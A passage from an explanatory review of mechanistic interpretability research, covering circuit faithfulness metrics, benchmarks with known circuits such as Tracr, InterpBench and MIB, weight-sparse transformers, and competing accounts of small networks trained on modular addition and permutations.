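To measure faithfulness, researchers must also choose what replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which is closest to the original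 hypothesis, the median faithfulness score was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they ablated every token position. It also fell when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages (resample ablation), though this drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.

An invented case shows how averages and single sentences can give such different results. Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the logit difference. Outside it is a head with activation b, and a later neuron lowers the logit difference by the size of b, whether b is positive or negative:

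logit difference = 4 − |b|

On the normal sentences b is 0, so the full model scores 4. On the sentences with three unrelated names, b is +3 half the time and −3 the other half. Mean ablation replaces b with its average, 0, so the circuit scores 4, or 100 per cent. Resample ablation inserts +3 or −3, and the circuit scores 1, or 25 per cent, either way. If the neuron subtracted b itself rather than its size, resampling would give scores of 1 and 7, which average 4, and the two methods would agree. They disagree because the neuron's response is not linear, as is usual in a neural network. Both scores are correct, but they measure the circuit under different conditions, since the outside head is silent under mean ablation and interferes under resampling.

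The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage is taken. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Averaging first gives 3/3, or 100 per cent. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 80 and 200, which average 140. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit substantially higher scores. Averaging first also hides how much the score varies between sentences. The middle half of the scores on individual sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

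Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices define the task. Setting a head's output to zero deletes all the information it carries, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and deletes only which name it is. A researcher who wants to know how the model comes to output a name at all should therefore use zeros. This is persuasive for the choice between zeros and averages, but I doubt it covers the rest. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average, and it's hard to see how that number changes the task.

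The same paper found a mismatch in ACDC's original evaluation. For the two compiled models, the answer key listed the edges that matter when an edge's value is replaced with zero, but the discovery methods used resampling. One edge carried only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling leaves it unchanged and a method that uses resampling should discard it. Once Miller and colleagues corrected the key to match resampling, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. The methods had looked faulty because of the mismatched key, even though the program inside each model was known exactly.

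### Which circuits pass a strict test

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits against three criteria for an ideal circuit. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, they remove the circuit and check that the remaining model's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. For minimality, they add random connections, which they assume are useless, to the circuit and check that each original connection matters more than the added ones.

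| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated phrase) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing notes in code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object circuit's failure on minimality is consistent with the earlier result, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose which other heads to remove first, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges in the intact circuit.

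A circuit can fail these demanding tests and still be informative. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits found in trained models are far from random collections of parts. But a circuit used to grade other methods has to meet a higher standard, because every superfluous edge in it counts against a method that correctly leaves the edge out. The researchers could remove 20 per cent of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

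### How much the circuit itself moves

The tests described so far all start from one published circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, instead varied the search for the circuit. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling sentences from the original dataset with replacement, and ran the full discovery procedure on each. They also paraphrased the sentences, changed the corrupted inputs, and switched between settings such as the mean and the median. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

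Circuits differed substantially under nearly every kind of change, in GPT-2 small and in two versions of a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. Fast approximations such as EAP explain only part of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge on every sentence in the indirect-object task, the effects still varied widely between sentences. An edge's importance is therefore an average over a spread of values, and a small shift in that average can move the edge across the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report a circuit's stability, as other scientists report a margin of error.

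Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report nearly the opposite, that EAP and its variants produce highly stable circuits when they resample the data. One likely reason is that their software scores whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges, which can differ between two circuits that use the same heads.

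Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found such a gap. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, some with all their weights and some with most weights held at zero, and asked whether the two kinds share a circuit. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the top ten attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the high figure depended on a fixed rule for choosing among them. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. For example, if 40 heads tie in both networks and the software always takes the first ten by number, the networks will appear to share all ten. If it instead picks ten at random for each network, they will share 2.5 on average.

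They add that the indirect-object task is similarly ambiguous. A corrupted sentence might swap the two names or alter the template, and each choice can make different heads look necessary. We can't tell from the model's behaviour whether that difference comes from its mechanism or from what each corruption leaves intact.

### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Some claims about this circuit are more detailed than a list of heads. For example, Wang and colleagues say that the S-inhibition heads send one signal about which name to avoid and another about its position. Researchers test such claims by patching only a subspace of an activation, meaning one or a few directions within it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a test can succeed for the wrong reason.

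In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, (u, v). The number u is +1 when the answer is the first name and −1 when it is the second, but no later part of the network uses it. The number v is always 0 on normal sentences, but a positive value would make later parts favour the first name. The network gets its answer from somewhere else. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from a sentence with activation (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0). This adds (1, 1) to the second activation, giving (0, 1). Because v is now 1, the output shifts towards the first name, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores the answer. Patching either number alone would have no effect, because later parts don't use u and v is 0 in both sentences. The diagonal patch has an effect because it uses the difference in u to change v, which the network itself never does.

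Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They argue that a researcher needs further evidence before concluding that the network uses the patched subspace, but they don't reject subspace patching.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that appeared in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Both groups accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about which further facts would make the explanation false. More patching cannot settle that until they agree on a definition. In the example above, I would side with Makelov and colleagues because v carries no information on any normal sentence.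 Illusions are much harder to distinguish from good explanations in real activations, which have hundreds of dimensions and few directions that are perfectly unread or perfectly silent.

### A standing review of published claims

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose changing how the field tracks such disputes. Their motivating example is two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about the same mechanism until a third reconciled them. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a published claim at any time, including results too small for a paper. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines. Experts would check these, and anyone could propose revisions. They also propose recording which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends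 on.

The record of dependencies would have helped most here. Anyone looking up a method's score would have seen that the score relied on the 2022 circuit, that the circuit had failed its hardest completeness test, and that its faithfulness depended on the ablation used. The rest of the proposal would probably have made less difference, because the main criticisms of this circuit were published in papers, starting with the original, rather than lost in private messages. A platform also needs people to keep using it, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and people can omit caveats when summarizing a web page just as they can when summarizing a paper.

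### Whether a better reference was available

Nobody independently knew the correct circuit, so this case cannot show that a method missed it, as the microprocessor case could. It does show the effect of unreliable baseline knowledge. Researchers ranked new methods against a list of components that its discoverers had already shown to be incomplete, and simple checks, such as using the same type of ablation for the method and the reference circuit, changed the results.

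More careful work on GPT-2 would have produced a better list of the circuit's parts, but that list still couldn't serve as the reference for every method. The right set of edges depends on whether the task includes deciding to output a name, and on whether the circuit includes backup heads that act only after other heads are damaged. Researchers have to settle those questions before they can judge whether a reference is correct, and even then several circuits may be equally good. One response has been to train a version of this circuit into a network, so that the intended answer is known from the start.

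## Transformers built to contain a known algorithm

Researchers can reliably know which algorithm a transformer runs if they choose the algorithm first and then make a transformer that runs it. They can write the weights directly, or train a network while forcing its parts to perform assigned functions. A third approach lets training determine the algorithm but restricts the network's connections so that people can read what it learned.

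### A program compiled into weights

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a compiler of the same name that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what a transformer's layers can do. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. The other kind selects a set of positions for each position and averages their values, as an attention head does.

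This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input x, a, c, x it works out as follows:

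| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each one can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of neurons or attention and assigns the blocks to layers. It also gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

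The residual stream for this program has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. The model has two attention layers alternating with two neuron layers. The first attention layer does nothing, because Tracr's models always start with an attention layer and this program's first step uses a neuron layer. The first neuron layer writes is_x, the second attention layer writes frac_prevs, and the last neuron layer does nothing. At the third position, the attention head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of x, a and c, so it writes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. A real attention head can't give a token a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes the weights on unselected tokens negligible.

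A circuit-finding method tested on this model should therefore keep the two middle layers and reject the other two. If it doesn't, the researcher can see which layers it got wrong.

### Why compiled weights look unlike trained ones

Training would be very unlikely to produce weights like these. Most of them are zero, and each variable has its own dimension or group of dimensions throughout the network, so nothing is in superposition. A researcher can read the variables off the activations one number at a time. RASP also cannot express a computation that makes one next word somewhat more likely than another, which is most of what a language model does.

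Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the other weights and trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising differences from the original model in the final output and after each layer. The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed stream discarded the tokens a, b and c, which the task does not need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

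The same procedure failed on a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity that stayed around 0.8. The original stored each token's target position as a list with a single 1 in it, so the third of five places was (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model seemed to store the position as the size of one number. Although the training was mild and left most of the weights frozen, it made the program unreliable as an answer key, because a researcher checking against the program would mark a method wrong for correctly reporting the new encoding.

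Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also concede that a method might depend on properties that trained models have and compiled ones lack. If so, even failure on compiled models would be hard to interpret.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new networks to carry out Tracr's programs. They build on interchange intervention training, which uses the interchange intervention to train a network rather than to test one. The researcher decides in advance which part of the network will hold which variable of the algorithm. During training, the variable and the matching part of the network both take their values from a second input. If the network's output then differs from the algorithm's, training adjusts the network's weights to bring the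 two closer.

This can leave parts outside the intended circuit doing real work. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x and then adds 2. The network has three parts, A, B and C, and A is supposed to hold 3x. Training might produce

output = A + B + C + 2, with A = 3x, B = x and C = −x

For x = 1, the output is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, which is correct. If A takes its value from a second input, x = 4, the output becomes 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the algorithm requires. But if only B takes its value from the second input, the output changes from 5 to 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8. B therefore affects the output, but the key excludes it from the circuit, so a method that correctly reported B would lose marks.

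The strict version therefore also swaps the parts that have no assigned role, and penalises the network if its output moves away from the correct answer. The total error that training reduces has three terms:

L = L(behaviour) + L(interchange) + w × L(strictness)

The first term compares the network's ordinary outputs with the correct ones. The second compares the network with the algorithm after matching swaps in both, and the third penalises any effect of the unassigned parts. Gupta and colleagues set w between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

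InterpBench contains 86 networks. In 85 of them the algorithm is a Tracr program, of which 26 were written with GPT-4's help and 59 came from another collection. The last network is a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer that implements a simplified, three-step indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues give the Tracr-based networks more attention heads than the programs need, so that a method has spare heads to reject. Their evaluation covers 16 of those networks and the indirect-object one.

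They trained each of the 16 transformers until it passed every swap on held-out inputs. In separate checks on single heads and neuron layers, parts outside the circuit had little effect on the output after strict training, but some had large effects after the ordinary version. The result also held when they replaced activations with averages, but not with zeros.

The failure with zeros probably occurs because the strictness term requires the unassigned parts not to vary with the input but still lets them contribute a constant. In the example, B could always be 7 and C always −3 if the last step subtracted 2 instead of adding it. Swapping B between inputs or replacing it with its average would then change nothing, but setting it to zero would change the answer for x = 1 from 5 to −2. Gupta and colleagues say the result may mean that their circuits are "not entirely true", but they also note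 that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The key is correct for methods that use swaps or averages, much as the corrected keys for ACDC's compiled models were correct only for resampling.

To test how realistic its networks are, InterpBench compares them with networks compiled by Tracr and with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. After the parts that ACDC rejected were removed from all three kinds, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. In an example layer, the InterpBench network's weights were also spread much like those of an ordinary network. InterpBench is therefore more realistic than Tracr, but the comparison is with tiny networks each trained on one task, not with language models.

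### How circuit-finding methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of true and false positives, as in the original tests of ACDC. ACDC did best overall, but edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches components on and off, did clearly worse than ACDC when it masked whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was about 0.74, meaning that a random ACDC score would be higher than a random subnetwork-probing score roughly 74 per cent of the time. A version of subnetwork probing that masked single connections came closer to ACDC but was still significantly worse.

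Subnetwork probing had looked about as good as ACDC when both were judged against circuits that people had found by hand. Transformers built to contain a known algorithm provided a better reference and revealed a difference between the two methods. This is direct evidence that unreliable baseline knowledge had been limiting comparisons.

Some of the gap may come from how the networks were trained. Subnetwork probing and EAP both depend on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. ACDC makes actual swaps instead of using gradients. EAP-IG does use gradients and still did well, so small gradients do not make every gradient-based method fail. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis because they reason that a method that fails on such simple networks will not be faithful on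 large ones. That inference is too strong if perfect training scores made the gradients unusually small.

### MIB and its one column of known answers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, mostly uses real language models instead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports on a public competition based on it. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion weights, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. They complete indirect-object sentences, add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, and answer multiple-choice questions about coloured objects and school science. MIB includes a model on a task only if it gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. Entrants must upload their results for scoring on hidden test sentences.

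The first track is about finding circuits. Each method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and MIB measures the faithfulness of each one:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m measures the preference for the correct answer, and the empty circuit has everything ablated. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If a circuit leaves out heads that lower m, f might be 1.3, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 for CMD. CMD is the better measure when the aim is to explain everything the model does.

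The second track involves locating the variables of an algorithm. An entrant supplies a featurizer, a function that translates activations into features, and says which feature holds the variable. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the right option, storing its position, fourth, and then printing the fourth letter, D. If the entrant has found the feature that holds the position, replacing its value with the one from a question whose right option is second should make the model print B. The track also includes a task in which methods must separate a city's country, continent and language.

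Neither track has a known answer for its real models. In the first, MIB can tell how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but not whether it is the right circuit. In the second, people wrote the algorithm, and nobody knows that the model follows it, so a low score could mean that the featurizer is bad or that the algorithm is wrong. The exception is a column in the first track that scores methods on InterpBench. These are some of the scores from that column, next to CMD on the indirect-object task:

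| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with swaps | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG on activations leads or ties for the lead in all three columns, but the other methods rank differently from column to column. EAP with averages comes second on the known circuit and is the worst real method on both language models. MIB tests circuits with swaps, which disadvantages methods that use averages, so this could be another mismatch between method and key. That mismatch would not explain why EAP-IG on inputs, which uses swaps, is much better than EAP with swaps on Qwen but no better on the known circuit. Plain EAP also does much better on the known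 circuit, relative to EAP-IG, than Gupta and colleagues found.

When MIB was released, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn a mask did best on the first track. On the second, methods trained on labelled examples of the variable did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons, which MIB defines as single dimensions of the activation. This agrees with the weak results of SAE probes, but MIB tests whether changing a feature has the predicted effect, which is closer to what circuit researchers need.

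The competition, whose results were published in November 2025, attracted few entrants, but they improved several scores. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect-object task, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method. Values this far above 1 mean that many of the circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose effect changed sign when they resampled the data. Their circuits had the best CMD on several tasks but did worse on Llama's multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for EAP with swaps. In the second track, one team made significant gains with non-linear featurizers. The competition shows progress in reproducing what models do, but none of the new circuit methods has a score on InterpBench, so it is unknown whether they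 are any better at finding a circuit that someone already knows.

### Realistic training or a known algorithm

Tracr's compressed sorter and InterpBench's small gradients illustrate two sides of a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm itself may be unlike anything in a natural network. Researchers therefore still need ordinary scientific caution when scores on such a benchmark rise.

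One of InterpBench's creators has replied that known answers still make the problem much smaller, because researchers only have to build a realistic enough model organism instead of ruling out every source of doubt about a method. On this view, InterpBench was a first attempt, and better-executed versions could gradually narrow the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest improvements such as putting many circuits into one network and assigning variables to directions within an activation instead of to whole heads.

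This is a reasonable plan, and both sides of the argument think tests with known answers are worth building. But it is much easier to check whether a network follows an algorithm than whether it is realistic inside. Researchers can check the first by making swaps, as InterpBench does. To check the second, they would have to compare the network with the mechanisms of natural networks, which they are still trying to discover. The available substitutes, such as the spread of the weights or the behaviour of ACDC, could look right even in a network that computes in a very unnatural way.

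### Making circuits small enough to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without choosing an algorithm for them to contain. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the network has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

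They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was frozen at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

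The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow every step. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues hope that a researcher could eventually find such a circuit without starting from the task.

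A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This mechanism predicts specific mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should misclassify it as flat. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model misclassify that list as nested. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the full model made the predicted mistake each time.

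Those successful predictions are better evidence than the small size of the circuits, because they were derived from the mechanism and could easily have been wrong. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so those models may count brackets in a similar way, though long lists could cause errors for other reasons.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. In a dense model, one weight can do something different in each of many circuits. The follow-up reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models, including a small Pythia model used as a control.

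The approach has serious limits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and many nodes in the harder circuits still have more than one function. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. The researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect to train a leading model this way.

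Gao and colleagues are also trying to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into the dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary. A bridge could also work because training made the two models' activations translatable, even if the models compute the answer differently.

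Weight-sparse models do not supply ground truth as Tracr does, because nobody chose the algorithm they implement. Any account of that algorithm depends on ablations, patching and human reading, and Gao and colleagues say that full confidence requires a stricter test than average ablation. But the circuits are small enough for a second researcher to check the whole explanation, which is not practical for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2.

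### What a failure or a success implies

Some existing methods miss part of the known circuit in compiled and InterpBench networks. By the test applied to the microprocessor, the methods are at fault, provided that the answer key suits the method. The mismatched keys above show that this condition has failed often enough to matter. A researcher who finds a failure on a known circuit should first repeat the test with the ablation that the key assumes, and check whether training left the gradients unusually small.

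A method's success on these networks transfers less well to language models, because these networks run one short algorithm and store each variable in a clear place, while a language model does many things at once using shared parts. The best evidence of transfer would be that a ranking of methods on known circuits predicted which ones did well on language models. MIB is set up to show this, but its few scores on known circuits agree only partly with its faithfulness scores, and the newest methods have not been tested on both.

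## Competing accounts of small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers have published conflicting accounts of small networks trained on the same arithmetic task. These networks learn their algorithms during training, whereas a compiled network runs one that a person chose. But they ought to be among the easiest trained networks to agree on, because the task is exactly defined and the inputs are few enough to test them all.

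### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

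Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotation. For a modulus P, its embeddings place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/P. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of the angle, and the attention and neuron layers combine those of the two inputs x and y by the rules

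cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The last step gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

With modulus 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the answer is 1. At frequency 1, 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the angle for 1. The table shows the score of every candidate at two frequencies.

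| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding the second widens the gap to 1.60, because different wrong answers score close to the correct one at each frequency. With modulus 113 and a frequency of 1, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

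Their evidence came from several parts of the network. Only six frequencies were prominent in the embeddings, and later layers used five of them. The neurons' activations contained the predicted cosines and sines of a + b, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. A sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric rules in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

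### The clock and the pizza

The evidence for this algorithm was strong, but it did not show that other networks trained on the same task would learn it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers with modulus 59. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer that learned the algorithm above, which they call the clock. Model A was the same except that its attention was constant, giving the inputs equal weight. Like Model B, it placed the numbers on circles, but it used the circles differently.

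The clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can help with. Model A instead averages the two points, giving the midpoint between them, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, as if finding its slice of a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. The pizza's scores are approximately

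score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The second factor is the clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. A clock would give that answer a score of 1 each time. A pizza would give it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. Using several circles helps with such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's circles, it answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

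Comparing final answers could not reveal this difference, since both models add correctly. Zhong and colleagues used two measurements that could:

- Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a score in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b. In a pizza it does, because only the average of the embeddings matters. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent.
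- Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference matters, as the pizza formula predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

They also tested the formulas directly. When they isolated one of Model A's main circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. Without a rival formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like a good fit.

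Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between constant and ordinary. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock algorithm, while those with wider layers tended to use the pizza algorithm. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The two algorithms therefore don't explain most of the networks in the study.

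### Two accounts of shuffling cards

A second dispute involved two research teams that studied the same kind of network, which was trained to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles, with this way of combining them, a group.

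Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g of a group so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining members. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

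The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b, so the product is the identity matrix and the trace is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine in the clock's formula. This made the clock a special case of an algorithm that could work for any finite group.

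In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. One assigns each shuffle +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a four-by-four matrix. Approximating the scores with these two representations alone cut the network's error on test data by 70 per cent. The embeddings also used about 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, which matches the one number and 16 matrix entries that the account requires.

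Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture but concluded instead that each neuron helps to determine whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, and that the output layer combines this information. A coset is the set of shuffles produced by combining one shuffle with every member of a smaller group inside the full one, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

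One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to one of positions 1 to 5, which adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 respectively to the neuron's input. The second shuffle moves a card from one of those positions to position 1, which adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 respectively. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 1, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel. They cancel only when the two positions match, so a nonzero total means the card doesn't end up in position 1. The neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them.

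Across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons fitted some set of cosets by Stander and colleagues' measure, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. The researchers also reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, which reduced accuracy to zero because the numbers no longer cancelled. Reversing both signs had no effect. Letting neurons output absolute values reduced the networks' error, as expected if negative totals carry useful information.

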